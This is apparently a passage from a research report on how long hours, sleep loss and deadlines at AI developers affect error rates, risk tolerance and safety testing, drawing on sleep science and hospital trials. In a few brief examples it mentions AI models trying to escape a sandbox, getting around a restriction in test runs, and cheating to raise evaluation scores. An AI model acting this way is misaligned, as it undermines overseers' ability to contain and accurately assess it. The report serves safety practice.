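There are more articles about working hours than independent sources of evidence. PYMNTS and Axios both summarised *The Wall Street Journal*, while TechSpot, Asia Business Daily and Realtid all relied on the BBC. The original reporting is based on conversations with a small fraction of the workforce, and OpenAI alone had more than 3,000 employees by mid-2025.

Press reports may overrepresent long weeks, because reporters look for striking cases and people with ordinary weeks have little reason to contact them. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell which teams they worked on. Lambert, who accepts that overwork happens, thinks much of the talk about it on social media is showing off. People also overstate their hours unintentionally, and comparisons with time diaries generally show that those who claim the longest weeks overstate them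 most. Some of the reported 90-hour weeks may therefore have been closer to 70 hours.

Ramp, which issues company payment cards, found a jump in weekend takeaway orders on its cards in San Francisco during 2025, according to Axios. This supports the claim that more people were working on Saturdays, and it doesn't rely on workers' own reports of their hours, which they may misremember or exaggerate. But the orders came from all kinds of companies, not only AI developers, and some companies may have become more generous about meals.

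The evidence therefore shows that extreme weeks happen at leading developers, but it is too weak to support an estimate of average hours. It is weakest for safety teams, whose hours matter most for safety. French-Owen's team was building a product, and the BBC's sources were engineers and technical staff whose exact roles are mostly unknown. Safety teams might work shorter hours than product teams because they have no launch of their own, or longer hours if a model is finished late and they have to test it in the last days before a fixed release date.

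A developer could measure its staff's working hours fairly cheaply. It would need to ask randomly chosen people from every team, including evaluation and security, to keep time diaries in randomly chosen weeks, both during sprints and outside them. Wrist sensors could estimate their sleep, and the on-call system already records who was woken at night. Timestamps on code would be a poor substitute, because a coding agent can keep working after its user has gone to bed. Anthropic has said that its Claude tool can work alone for seven hours on some tasks.

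Outside researchers should hold each employee's record of hours worked. If managers could see these records, employees who feared a harsh performance review would have a reason to inflate their hours. The researchers would get the clearest comparison of hours before and after an event from a rival's surprise launch, because the developer could not have planned its own busy period around it.

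## What long hours and lost sleep do to skilled work

Long hours leave less time for sleep and keep people working late at night, when they perform worst. Sleep researchers have measured the damage precisely, but mostly with very simple tests. Hospital trials are closer to work at an AI developer because they counted serious mistakes by skilled people, but their results conflict.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

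Alertness depends largely on sleep pressure and the body clock. Sleep pressure builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The body clock runs on a roughly 24-hour cycle and promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, explain that subtracting the clock's push for wakefulness from sleep pressure gives a rough measure of how impaired someone will be.

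On a normal day, sleep pressure and the body clock's signal to stay awake roughly cancel out. Both are low in the morning and rise together, so alertness stays fairly level until late evening. The clock's signal then fades while sleep pressure keeps growing, so someone still working at 4 a.m. has little to offset it. By the following afternoon they may perform somewhat better, even after more hours awake, because the clock is promoting wakefulness again, and they could easily mistake this for recovery.

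*The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces the model to animal experiments done more than forty years ago. The model remains a major framework in sleep science, although *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) describes human results that conflict with it as well as results that support it.

Researchers usually measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance task. For ten minutes, a person presses a button each time a signal appears, which happens at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. Rested people rarely lapse. In one experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours and took the test every two hours. They lapsed more with each day awake, especially at night. After two nights with seven hours in bed, their performance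 was almost back to normal.

### Two weeks of short nights

Few engineers stay awake for three nights, but many probably lose an hour or two of sleep night after night. In a 2003 experiment, also described by Van Dongen and Dinges, researchers randomly assigned 34 healthy adults living in a laboratory to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. The eight-hour group, who slept for about seven hours, hardly changed. The six-hour group lapsed more and more, and by the end their deficits matched those of people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. The four-hour group came close to the daytime level of people awake for 88 hours.

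The participants were largely unaware of their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then levelled off while their performance kept getting worse, and the six-hour group felt about as sleepy as the four-hour group. If a manager asks a team halfway through a sprint whether they are too tired to continue, they may answer honestly but underestimate how much fatigue is affecting their work.

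Such small losses matter partly because they add up. The researchers found that lapses rose almost linearly with the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, an excess of 2.2 hours. Over 14 days that comes to about 30 hours, the same excess as staying awake for 46 hours straight.

The two-process model has trouble explaining this steady build-up. In the model, sleep pressure falls faster when it starts higher, so after a few short nights the body should reach a new balance and performance should stop getting worse. Some researchers think that extra waking time has a lasting harmful effect of its own, while others think that repeated short nights make people more sensitive to sleep loss. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) also reports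 a steady increase in lapses over a week, but in volunteers allowed only three hours in bed a night.

Reaction tests are a poor guide to how well people do arithmetic, let alone research, so the 2003 experiment included a test of adding and subtracting. People with eight hours in bed improved steadily with practice. Those with four hours hardly improved, but they didn't get worse. Without the rested group, short nights would have seemed harmless. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing a team's output before and after a month of late nights, particularly if the team was also learning a new system.

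People may recover more slowly from many short nights than from one long stretch awake. After the fortnight, two nights with eight hours in bed only partly reduced the lapses. These are group averages, so a few very vulnerable people could account for the slow recovery. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes another experiment, in which people spent five nights with four hours in bed and then had one recovery night of up to ten hours. Some abilities improved more with a longer recovery night, but sustained attention did not. A free weekend after a sprint may therefore not be enough. OpenAI's week off in 2025 was more promising, although neither experiment shows how long full recovery takes.

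People also differ a great deal in how much lost sleep impairs them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that this vulnerability is a stable trait. If people who can't tolerate long hours tend to leave AI developers, laboratory averages may overstate the impairment among those who remain. But feeling fine is poor evidence that someone is unusually resistant to sleep loss.

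### Time awake compared with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, found that moderate fatigue impaired performance more than drinking to the legal limit did. Other researchers later compared the effects of time awake and alcohol in 39 transport and army employees. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they responded up to 50% more slowly on some tests than they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the limit for drivers in many countries. After longer periods awake, they performed as poorly as they did at 0.1%.

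A person who gets up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by midnight, which is not extreme. Anyone who got up at that time before the launch of OpenAI's Codex and stayed until 4 a.m. to deploy the server software had been awake for 21 hours. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* reports tests of people who had also been awake for 21 hours by early morning. They were sleepier and less vigilant than rested participants, and processed information more slowly.

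Comparing tiredness to drunkenness makes the effect vivid, but the comparison is easy to take too far. It is based on tests of reaction, coordination and similar skills, which matter more for driving a lorry than for deciding whether an evaluation is sound. Alcohol also affects mood and judgment differently from tiredness, so the two are not fully equivalent.

### Fewer errors on shorter shifts

The best evidence that lost sleep causes serious mistakes comes from two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year of training. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work. Each stayed overnight every third night and was scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours in one stretch. On the new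 schedule, four interns shared the work, and each was scheduled for 60 to 63 hours a week, with about 16 hours in one stretch. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers chose at random which schedule went with which unit.

Doctors followed the interns day and night to record suspected errors. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule an intern had been on, then judged each case. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

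Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the new one (136.0 versus 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). Serious medication errors were 21% more common on the traditional schedule, and serious diagnostic errors, such as misreading a test, were 5.6 times as common. The diagnostic figure is the most striking for safety evaluation, which also involves interpreting ambiguous evidence, but it depends on very few cases. The published rates imply about 24 such errors on the traditional schedule and three on the new one.

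Staff caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. The trial found no significant difference in preventable harm, but it was far too small to rule one out. It would have had only an 11% chance of detecting a true 25% difference in preventable harm caused by interns.

It is also hard to say which change helped. The new schedule eliminated the longest shifts, cut actual work by almost 20 hours a week, gave interns nearly an hour more sleep a day and added a fourth intern. For handovers, the hospital had an hour's overlap each evening and a standard form that interns used on both schedules.

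### More errors on shorter shifts

Sixteen years later, a larger trial called ROSTERS produced a result that the researchers had not expected. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which took place in six American intensive care units for children. This time the doctors were residents in at least their second year of training. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with a maximum of 16 hours, in randomised order.

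The shorter shifts cut residents' average working time from 68 to 62 hours a week, and residents slept almost four hours more. The share of days on which they got less than four hours' sleep fell from 25% to 9%, and they did better on tests of attention. Yet they made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and periods, the risk was 53% higher.

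The most likely explanation is workload. Residents had an average of 8.8 patients each on the shorter shifts, up from 6.7, because the hospitals had reduced hours without adding enough doctors. In the 2004 trial, the fourth intern had kept the daily workload about the same. The results at individual hospitals fit this explanation. Errors increased at the three hospitals where residents already had the most patients. At the hospital where they had the fewest, the error rate on shorter shifts was about a quarter of the rate on long ones. The error rate did not clearly change at the other two hospitals.

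Landrigan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of workload statistically. When they treated workload as a continuous number, shorter shifts reduced errors by 46%. When they sorted it into four bands, the reduction shrank to 26%, and with three bands it became an increase of 32%. They had only twelve workload averages, one for each hospital on each schedule, which is very little information for separating the effect of workload from that of shift length. They rightly call the finding exploratory.

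Handovers are a weaker explanation for the errors than workload. They might also have caused some, since shorter shifts mean that doctors pass on more patients to colleagues who know them less well. But evening handovers increased at all six hospitals, while errors rose at only three, and in the 2004 trial errors fell even though handovers had become more frequent. Some hospitals may have managed handovers better than others, however.

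### Trials that counted deaths

Two bigger trials found that limits on shift length made little difference. FIRST randomly assigned 118 American surgical training programmes to keep existing shift limits or follow looser ones. PSNet's *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2017) reports no significant difference in deaths or serious complications. iCOMPARE, a similar trial in internal medicine, found no change in deaths.

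These trials tested the effect of permitting long shifts and did not compare tired doctors with rested ones. The looser rules in FIRST still capped the work week at 80 hours, and neither trial specified how hospitals should replace the long shifts. Researchers found no difference in sleep or alertness between the two groups of residents in iCOMPARE. If the looser rules did not reduce residents' sleep, they could hardly have harmed patients through lost sleep. Landrigan and colleagues add that first-year surgeons spend little of their time operating and that iCOMPARE was probably too small.

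Deaths are also an imprecise measure of mistakes, because senior doctors, nurses and pharmacists intercept many errors and most patients survive the rest. The 2004 trial and ROSTERS counted errors directly, so the four results can all be true. Lost sleep seems to make a doctor more likely to err, extra patients can outweigh the benefit of more sleep, and other staff prevent most errors from killing anyone. The evidence for the effect of extra patients is the weakest.

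Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, combined 108 studies, eight of them randomised. In the trials that measured deaths within 30 days, the risk was 2% higher with shorter shifts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all the studies of shifts limited to 16 hours, the odds of death were 16% lower. That figure relies heavily on comparisons of hospitals before and after a rule change, so it may partly reflect general improvements in medicine over time. Outside surgery, the apparent benefit of shorter shifts in general disappeared when the reviewers excluded studies that covered more than five years. They found no clear effect on complications.

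Surveys show a much stronger connection between hours and mistakes. According to *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents*, a study that followed more than 4,800 senior residents over eight years found that the risk of errors and injuries rose once they worked more than 48 hours a week, and doubled above 60. Among the 661 residents in *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, those who slept less than six hours on working days had 66% higher odds of reporting an error. But residents in both studies reported their own errors, and those who feel exhausted may remember their mistakes more readily. People who work more hours also have more opportunities to make a mistake.

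Most of these doctors worked shifts longer than an ordinary day at a technology company. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* describes a British comparison with more familiar hours, in which junior doctors limited to 48 hours a week were less likely to make errors than those limited to 56.

### Programmers after a sleepless night

There is far less evidence on software engineering. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues gave 45 Italian computer science students 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a word game with fiddly rules about vowels and punctuation. Twenty-three of them had agreed to stay awake the night before. The researchers gave these 23 a reaction test and excluded eight from the main analysis because at least one of their scores was better than when rested. On average, the rested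 students' programs passed 28.6% of 13 hidden checks, and the sleepless students' programs passed 14.4%.

This result is less alarming than it looks, because the hidden checks covered the whole task and a program failed them for unfinished features as well as for wrong code. Students who worked slowly but correctly would have scored badly. The difference is about two checks out of 13. The students also chose whether to stay up, and the statistical range of plausible effects runs from small to very large. Differences in how active the students were and how well they followed the required method were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

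An analysis the researchers added later points more directly to carelessness. The sleepless students spent a larger share of their actions correcting syntax errors, such as a mistyped name. A compiler catches most of these immediately, but if a tired engineer writes a scorer that rewards the wrong behaviour, the code may run perfectly. The experiment provides no evidence on how often tired people make that kind of mistake. Fucci and colleagues cite a survey of 311 professional developers who blamed fatigue for logical mistakes that caused bugs, but these were their own impressions.

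They also describe a much larger study that matched sleep data from wearable devices with the typing and clicking of more than 31,000 people using Microsoft's search engine. After a night of less than six hours, people were up to 4% slower. After two such nights in a row, their speed could take six days to recover fully. The study suggests that the slow recovery seen in laboratories also happens in ordinary life, though a 4% delay in typing is trivial in itself and the study did not count errors.

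Companies record the time of every code change, so it should be possible to check whether changes made at night contain more bugs. Code submitted to open-source projects in the small hours seems to have been buggier, but a timestamp doesn't record how long the programmer had slept. A change made at 2 a.m. may be an emergency repair, a hobbyist's contribution after a full day at another job, or routine work by someone who gets up at noon.

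### What the hours from 56 to 70 add

Even rested people may achieve little in the last hours of a very long week. The classic figures come from British munitions factories in the First World War, where the government wanted to know whether shorter hours would reduce shell production. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed 122 weekly records of output from four groups of workers. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each additional hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours.

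Suppose a worker finishes 100 shells in a 56-hour week, or about 1.8 an hour. On Pencavel's curve, a 70-hour week also produces about 100, rather than the 125 it would produce if output rose in proportion to hours. The 14 extra hours add almost nothing, and the average falls to about 1.4 an hour.

This result partly reflects the quadratic curve that Pencavel fitted to the longer weeks. The curve is symmetrical about its peak, so if it peaks at 63 hours, output must be equal at 56 and 70 hours. Few of the weeks were longer than 63 hours, and Pencavel concludes more cautiously that above 60 hours, output hardly depends on hours. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* quotes another of Pencavel's estimates, in which 1% more hours above the threshold brings only 0.17% more output. At that rate, the worker would finish about 104 shells in 70 hours. Allowing for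 statistical uncertainty, the gain could be anywhere from zero to eight shells.

Eight people working 70 hours and ten people working 56 both supply 560 hours of labour, but by either estimate the ten would produce 20% to 25% more.

Working on Sunday also reduced output, by about 10% for the same weekly hours. By these figures, 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) proposes that this is because a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one begins.

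These hours were not randomly assigned but varied with military demand, illness, holidays and shortages of material, some of which could have affected output directly. The records may also understate the harm, because workers who became ill from long hours were missing from the figures. Pencavel did not analyse defects, so the results do not rule out that a 70-hour week produced as many shells as a 56-hour week but more defective ones.

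Modern evidence is less discouraging. In a call centre study that soon.works also summarises, agents who worked 1% more hours in a day handled about 0.9% more calls, and there was no threshold beyond which extra time stopped helping. But call centre agents presumably seldom work 60-hour weeks, so this doesn't contradict Pencavel's findings about very long weeks.

### Which findings apply to AI developers

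The findings about sustained attention probably transfer best. A researcher reading agent transcripts has to stay alert through many pages with nothing wrong, and an engineer checking a sandbox has to notice the one setting that leaves it connected to the internet. *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect* (Tucker et al., 2009) found that sleep loss impaired people's ability to stay focused on a task over minutes, but not their ability to prepare a response over seconds. A tired reviewer might therefore seem sharp in a short conversation and still miss a problem late in a long transcript.

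Staff on call may also have to work just after waking, when people perform poorly. This effect, called sleep inertia, is worse at night and when people are already short of sleep. Van Dongen and Dinges describe volunteers who took two-hour naps every 12 hours during 88 hours of otherwise continuous wakefulness. The naps prevented much of the decline in attention, but the volunteers were impaired immediately after each one. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. because a model has tried to leave its sandbox may have to make an important decision before this impairment wears off.

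People at AI developers may care far more about their work than laboratory volunteers care about their tasks, and that motivation probably helps for a while. But the interns in Boston were looking after critically ill patients and still made more serious errors on the longer schedule. Their diagnostic errors are also the best evidence that lost sleep affects expert judgment as well as reaction time, although the number of cases was small.

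The thresholds of 49 and 63 hours come from munitions work and should not be applied to research. A shell-maker repeats one operation, while a researcher may do more valuable work in one afternoon than in the rest of the month. Someone who has spent six hours tracing a fault in a training run may reasonably want to finish that night, since a colleague taking over would need time to understand it and might miss something. Long days could be more productive in research than in a factory because they avoid such interruptions, but there don't seem to be good measurements of this.

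The 36% difference in errors between the interns' schedules also doesn't predict how many more errors an AI developer's staff would make. Those interns regularly worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch, which is much more like the night before the Codex launch than an ordinary 60-hour week. Working ten hours a day for six days leaves time for seven or eight hours' sleep, and the sleep experiments give little reason to expect many extra errors from someone who gets that much. But a 90-hour week takes up almost 13 hours of every day, and most people working one would probably lose sleep.

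ROSTERS is probably the most useful of the hospital trials for a developer that wants to protect its testers. If a team must read 2,000 transcripts before a fixed release date, and its managers cut the working day from 12 hours to 9 without adding people, each tester has to read a third more transcripts an hour. The testers might then miss more problems even though they would be better rested.

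## How tiredness and deadlines change the willingness to take risks

Tired people sometimes take risks that they would refuse when rested, but in experiments the effect is usually small, and some experiments find the opposite. Part of the confusion comes from failing to separate errors in estimating a risk from changes in how much risk people will accept. Suppose a team normally releases a model only if it thinks the chance of a serious incident is below 1%, and the true chance is 3%. The team might release the model because it misreads its tests and puts the chance at 0.5%, or because it correctly estimates 3% but now accepts anything below 5%. Only the second is a change in risk tolerance, but an experimenter who only counts risky decisions can't tell which one occurred.

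### A night without sleep

In an early experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 young adults as they gambled after 24 hours awake (*Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses following risky decisions*, 2007). Riskier choices produced more activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards. Losses produced less activity than usual in the insula, which is involved in emotion, even when volunteers only watched a computer gamble. But the sleep-deprived volunteers did not choose the risky option more often, according to a news release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine.

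A second experiment did find a change in behaviour. Venkatraman, Huettel and colleagues (2011), in *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences*, asked people to improve gambles that each had five possible outcomes, some gains and some losses. After a night awake, participants did less to reduce the losses and more to increase the gains. According to Duke Health, the 29 participants had an average age of 22, and not all of them changed in this way. Venkatraman suggested that measures to keep people alert might not correct the bias. If so, coffee could keep a team awake through a late meeting without restoring its usual caution, though the experiment did not test this.

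The shift towards gains may not be a change in preference. Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015) point out in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* that the 2011 experiment found no change in loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses over gains of the same size. They then designed an experiment to separate what people want from how they use information. Another 29 young adults chose between sure amounts and gambles, once when rested and once after a night awake. The researchers worked out how good a gamble had to be before each person accepted it half the time. Lack of sleep did not change this measure or loss aversion.

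When gains were at stake, however, sleepless participants relied less on a gamble's average payoff, which takes some calculation, and more on the chance of winning, which was shown on the screen. Someone who looks mainly at the odds will take a sure $4 over a 25% chance of $40, even though the gamble pays $10 on average. The same person might give up the $4 for a 75% chance of $5.30, which pays slightly less than $4 on average. This person would seem timid in the first case and reckless in the second without any change in their appetite for risk. The result is not conclusive, because the sample was small and six or seven people's choices about gains gave no usable measure of preference.

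Many of the experiments that do find bolder choices use games in which players learn the risks as they go. *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation* (Killgore, Balkin and Wesensten, 2006) used a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money over time. Rested players learned to avoid these decks, but after 49 hours awake the same players drew from them more often as the game went on. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a dice game with 37 male students who were kept awake for 36 hours. The students bet more riskily and made less use of bad results, but they used good results just as well as before. The changes in mood, attention and betting often appeared after only 15 or 20 hours awake.

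Players who don't learn from their losses will keep making bad bets even if they dislike risk as much as before. Staff at an AI developer also learn about risk from bad results, so a tired team might be slow to learn from a failed test while remembering all the ones the model passed, though nobody seems to have studied this with test reports.

Other experiments have found that sleep loss has no effect on risk-taking or reduces it. In *Sleep deprivation attenuates neural responses to outcomes from risky decision-making* (2024), 56 adults pumped up a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. The experiment found no change in risk-taking after a sleepless night. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* (2024), people playing a similar game took fewer risks after 29.5 hours awake.

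Sex may explain some of the disagreement. Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2022), in *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction on risk preference*, tested 47 adults after either a night awake or four nights with four hours in bed each. Women became more cautious about gains after both kinds of sleep loss. Men became bolder about losses, but only after the night awake. But there were only about a dozen people of each sex in each sleep-loss condition, and the researchers had expected the same pattern for gains and losses.

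Reviews that count studies make the effect of sleep loss look more certain. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (2025) covers 25 articles, 16 of which linked sleep loss to worse decisions. In an earlier review, summarised in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage*, 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. These counts ignore the size of the effects and don't separate failures of learning from changes in preference. They may also overstate how often sleep loss affects decisions, because journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

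### Weeks of short nights

Staff in a long sprint are more likely to sleep too little for weeks than to miss a whole night. McElroy and Dickinson's *Winning and Losing* describes a 2017 experiment in which 14 young men chose between a smaller sure payment and a larger uncertain one. They took more risks after seven nights of five hours in bed each, but did not notice the change. A single night without sleep did not increase risk-taking.

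But *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency* (Sundelin, Bayard and colleagues, 2019) found no change in gambling after two nights with four hours in bed. Both results could be right if the effect takes several days to build up, as the loss of attention does.

McElroy and Dickinson's own experiment was larger and closer to ordinary life. They had 149 young adults sleep at home for about 5.6 hours a night in one week and 7.2 hours in another, with a week of normal sleep in between. After each test week, participants chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble worth the same on average. Some chose at a time of day that suited them, and others at a bad time, such as 7:30 a.m. for people who are at their best in the evening.

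Sleeping an hour and a half less each night raised the share of risky choices by 3.6 percentage points at a good time of day but made practically no difference at a bad time. Wording had a larger effect: describing the sure option as losing $7 out of $10, rather than keeping $3, raised the share by about nine points.

Irregular sleep may also affect risk-taking. Dickinson and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of self-selected short sleep on monetary risk taking*, studied people who chose their own bedtimes. Those whose sleep varied more took more risks to avoid losses, while the length of their sleep made no clear difference. Engineers on call almost inevitably sleep irregularly, so the finding may be relevant to them. However, people with irregular sleep may differ from others in many ways, so the study can't show that irregular sleep caused the greater risk-taking.

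### Choosing against the clock

A deadline leaves even rested people less time to think. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) limited the time people had to choose between gambles. Time pressure had no effect on risk-taking when only gains were at stake, but it made people more cautious when only losses were. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, people under time pressure became more averse to losses and keener on gains, depending on how the researchers presented the choice. Kocher and colleagues suggest that hurried people pay more attention to whether they will reach a target, such as breaking even.

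Later experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries contradicted the result for losses. People who had to answer within seven seconds took more risks to avoid losses, and were somewhat more cautious about gains, than people who had to wait before answering. This comparison was different, since making people wait could itself change their choices, but the two sets of results don't support any simple rule about how hurry affects risk tolerance.

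Both also concern decisions made in seconds. A developer's deadline is usually days away, and its main effect is probably to limit what people can find out. A team with two days left can't run a five-day test, even if the pressure doesn't affect its judgment.

### Pressing on with a plan

As people get close to a goal, they often continue with a plan that no longer fits the situation. Aviation researchers call this plan-continuation bias. For example, a crew preparing to land may continue as the weather at the airport gets worse, and land in conditions it would not have accepted at the start of the flight.

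In the 1990s, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared the paths of airliners arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth with the positions of thunderstorms. Crews were more likely to fly through a storm if they were close to the airport, running late, flying after dark or following another aircraft. Planes near the runway have less room to go around a storm, which explains some of this behavior. But running late doesn't make a storm safer, and the fact that the plane ahead got through is only weak evidence that the next one will.

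Signs that a plan is failing tend to appear gradually, after much clearer evidence that the plan was good. Abandoning it also creates new work when the crew is busiest. Some crews may not realise how much the risk has grown, while others do and continue because a diversion would be costly. Investigators often can't tell these cases apart.

Tiredness may make it harder to change plans. In a marketing game in the late 1990s, players who had been awake for about a day and a half stuck to tactics that had stopped working, although they could still follow a written argument. Accident investigators have found similar persistence in tired pilots. Shortly before midnight on June 1, 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 landed at Little Rock in a severe thunderstorm and ran off the runway, killing 11 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew should have abandoned the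 approach, and that fatigue and the stress of trying to land had impaired their performance.

### Prizes for finishing first

Even a rested person who understands the risks may have good reason to gamble if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose a rival will finish with 10 points. You can choose a safe project that will bring you 9 points, or a bold one that has a 40% chance of bringing 12 and otherwise brings nothing. The bold project averages only 4.8 points, but it is your only chance of winning. If the safe project would bring 11 points, choosing it would guarantee you the win. Economists call such contests tournaments, and their theory predicts that people who are behind will gamble and people who are ahead will play safe.

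Competitors who are behind sometimes take more risks, but not consistently. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, which makes their risk-taking unusually easy to measure. In international competitions, those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took less. Early research on investment funds found that managers who were losing at mid-year took bigger risks in the second half, but later work with daily figures found little evidence of this.

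The theory applies to individuals as well as companies. If an AI developer promotes whichever team leader ships first, each leader has a reason to risk shipping with limited testing, even if the company has no close rival.

### The night before a launch

A hypothetical developer plans to launch a model at 9 a.m. Six people meet at 11 p.m. the night before. They have slept about six hours a night for two weeks and have been awake since 7 a.m. In a late test, the model tried to get around a restriction in 3 of 200 runs. The test environment may be faulty, or the model may really behave this way. A proper retest would take two days, and a rival will probably launch that week.

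The six people first have to interpret the result. If tiredness makes people rely on whichever number is easiest to use, they may be reassured by the 98.5% of runs that were clean. At a million uses a day, the remaining 1.5% would mean 15,000 attempts. It is conjecture that tiredness would affect them this way, because Mullette-Gillman and colleagues studied people who had missed a whole night's sleep and were choosing between sums of money. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes somewhat closer evidence, an experiment in which several short nights made people worse at combining different sources of information about probabilities. The six people have to combine information in this way when they weigh the 3 bad runs against earlier tests and what they know about the environment.

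Two weeks of short nights might also make the people deciding whether to delay a launch more willing to accept a risk that they have estimated correctly, and they might not notice the change. If the effect is as small as McElroy and Dickinson found, it would change only decisions that were already close. The chair's wording could easily matter more. People may gamble to avoid a loss if the chair describes a delay as losing the launch date, but they may be more careful if the chair describes it as keeping a model that customers can trust. Experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results about whether hurry strengthens or weakens this effect of wording.

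Plan-continuation bias would lead the group to ask whether three bad runs are enough to cancel a launch, when they should ask whether they would have scheduled it had they known about those runs. Blaming the runs on a faulty environment is convenient because it lets the launch go ahead. The evidence for this bias comes mainly from flight crews, who share the danger of their decisions, though critics have drawn a similar lesson from the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The rival is a further reason to launch if the developer is slightly behind, but a much weaker one if the developer has a comfortable lead.

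The meeting could improve the decision or make it worse. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already favour, so six people who lean towards launching may leave more certain than they arrived. But colleagues can catch each other's mistakes. In an experiment with officer cadets, tired individuals kept using a familiar method to solve problems when a simpler one would have worked, while tired groups did about as well as rested ones.

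These effects can't be assumed to add up. In McElroy and Dickinson's experiment, short sleep and a bad time of day each seemed to increase risk-taking, but the two together increased it no more than either did alone. Nobody appears to have tested tiredness, a deadline and a rival together, let alone with experts making decisions about an AI model.

A developer could use its meetings about whether to launch a model to check whether tired staff misjudge risk or accept more of it. Before any discussion, each person would privately write down the chance that the model is dangerous and the highest chance at which they would still launch. Rested colleagues who had not worked on the project would answer the same questions from the same test results. If the tired group gave lower estimates of the danger, it would probably be misjudging the risk. If its estimates matched but it would launch at a higher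 chance of harm, its risk tolerance would be the more likely problem. The developer would also need to question the same people when they were rested, because those who built a model may be more optimistic about it even then.

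## What is lost when safety testing is shortened

A short testing window leaves staff with less rest and the developer with less evidence. Even a well-rested team cannot finish a two-day retest overnight. How much evidence the developer loses depends on which parts of the testing the team drops, and the easiest parts to drop are often those that would have made the model look more dangerous.

### What testers do with their time

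Testers first need a test that is hard enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, so Anthropic could no longer use its existing hacking tests to track progress. OpenAI had a similar problem that August with its model Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

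Testers also have to draw out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation. A first attempt often understates a model's ability because the model lacks a useful tool or the instructions don't suit it. The result can also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic also tested versions without safety training, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

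Testers repeat each task because models behave differently from one run to the next. They read transcripts to check whether a broken tool caused a low score or cheating caused a high one. The written findings, colleagues' comments and the final decision come afterwards, as they did with Mythos Preview. Extra staff can't shorten these last steps much, because a report has to be written before colleagues can review it.

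If a team runs out of time, it will probably cut elicitation (trying to draw out the model's best performance) and repeated runs first, because the results look complete without them. Both cuts make the model look safer, since weak elicitation understates what the model can do and fewer runs turn up fewer failures.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually solve

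(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

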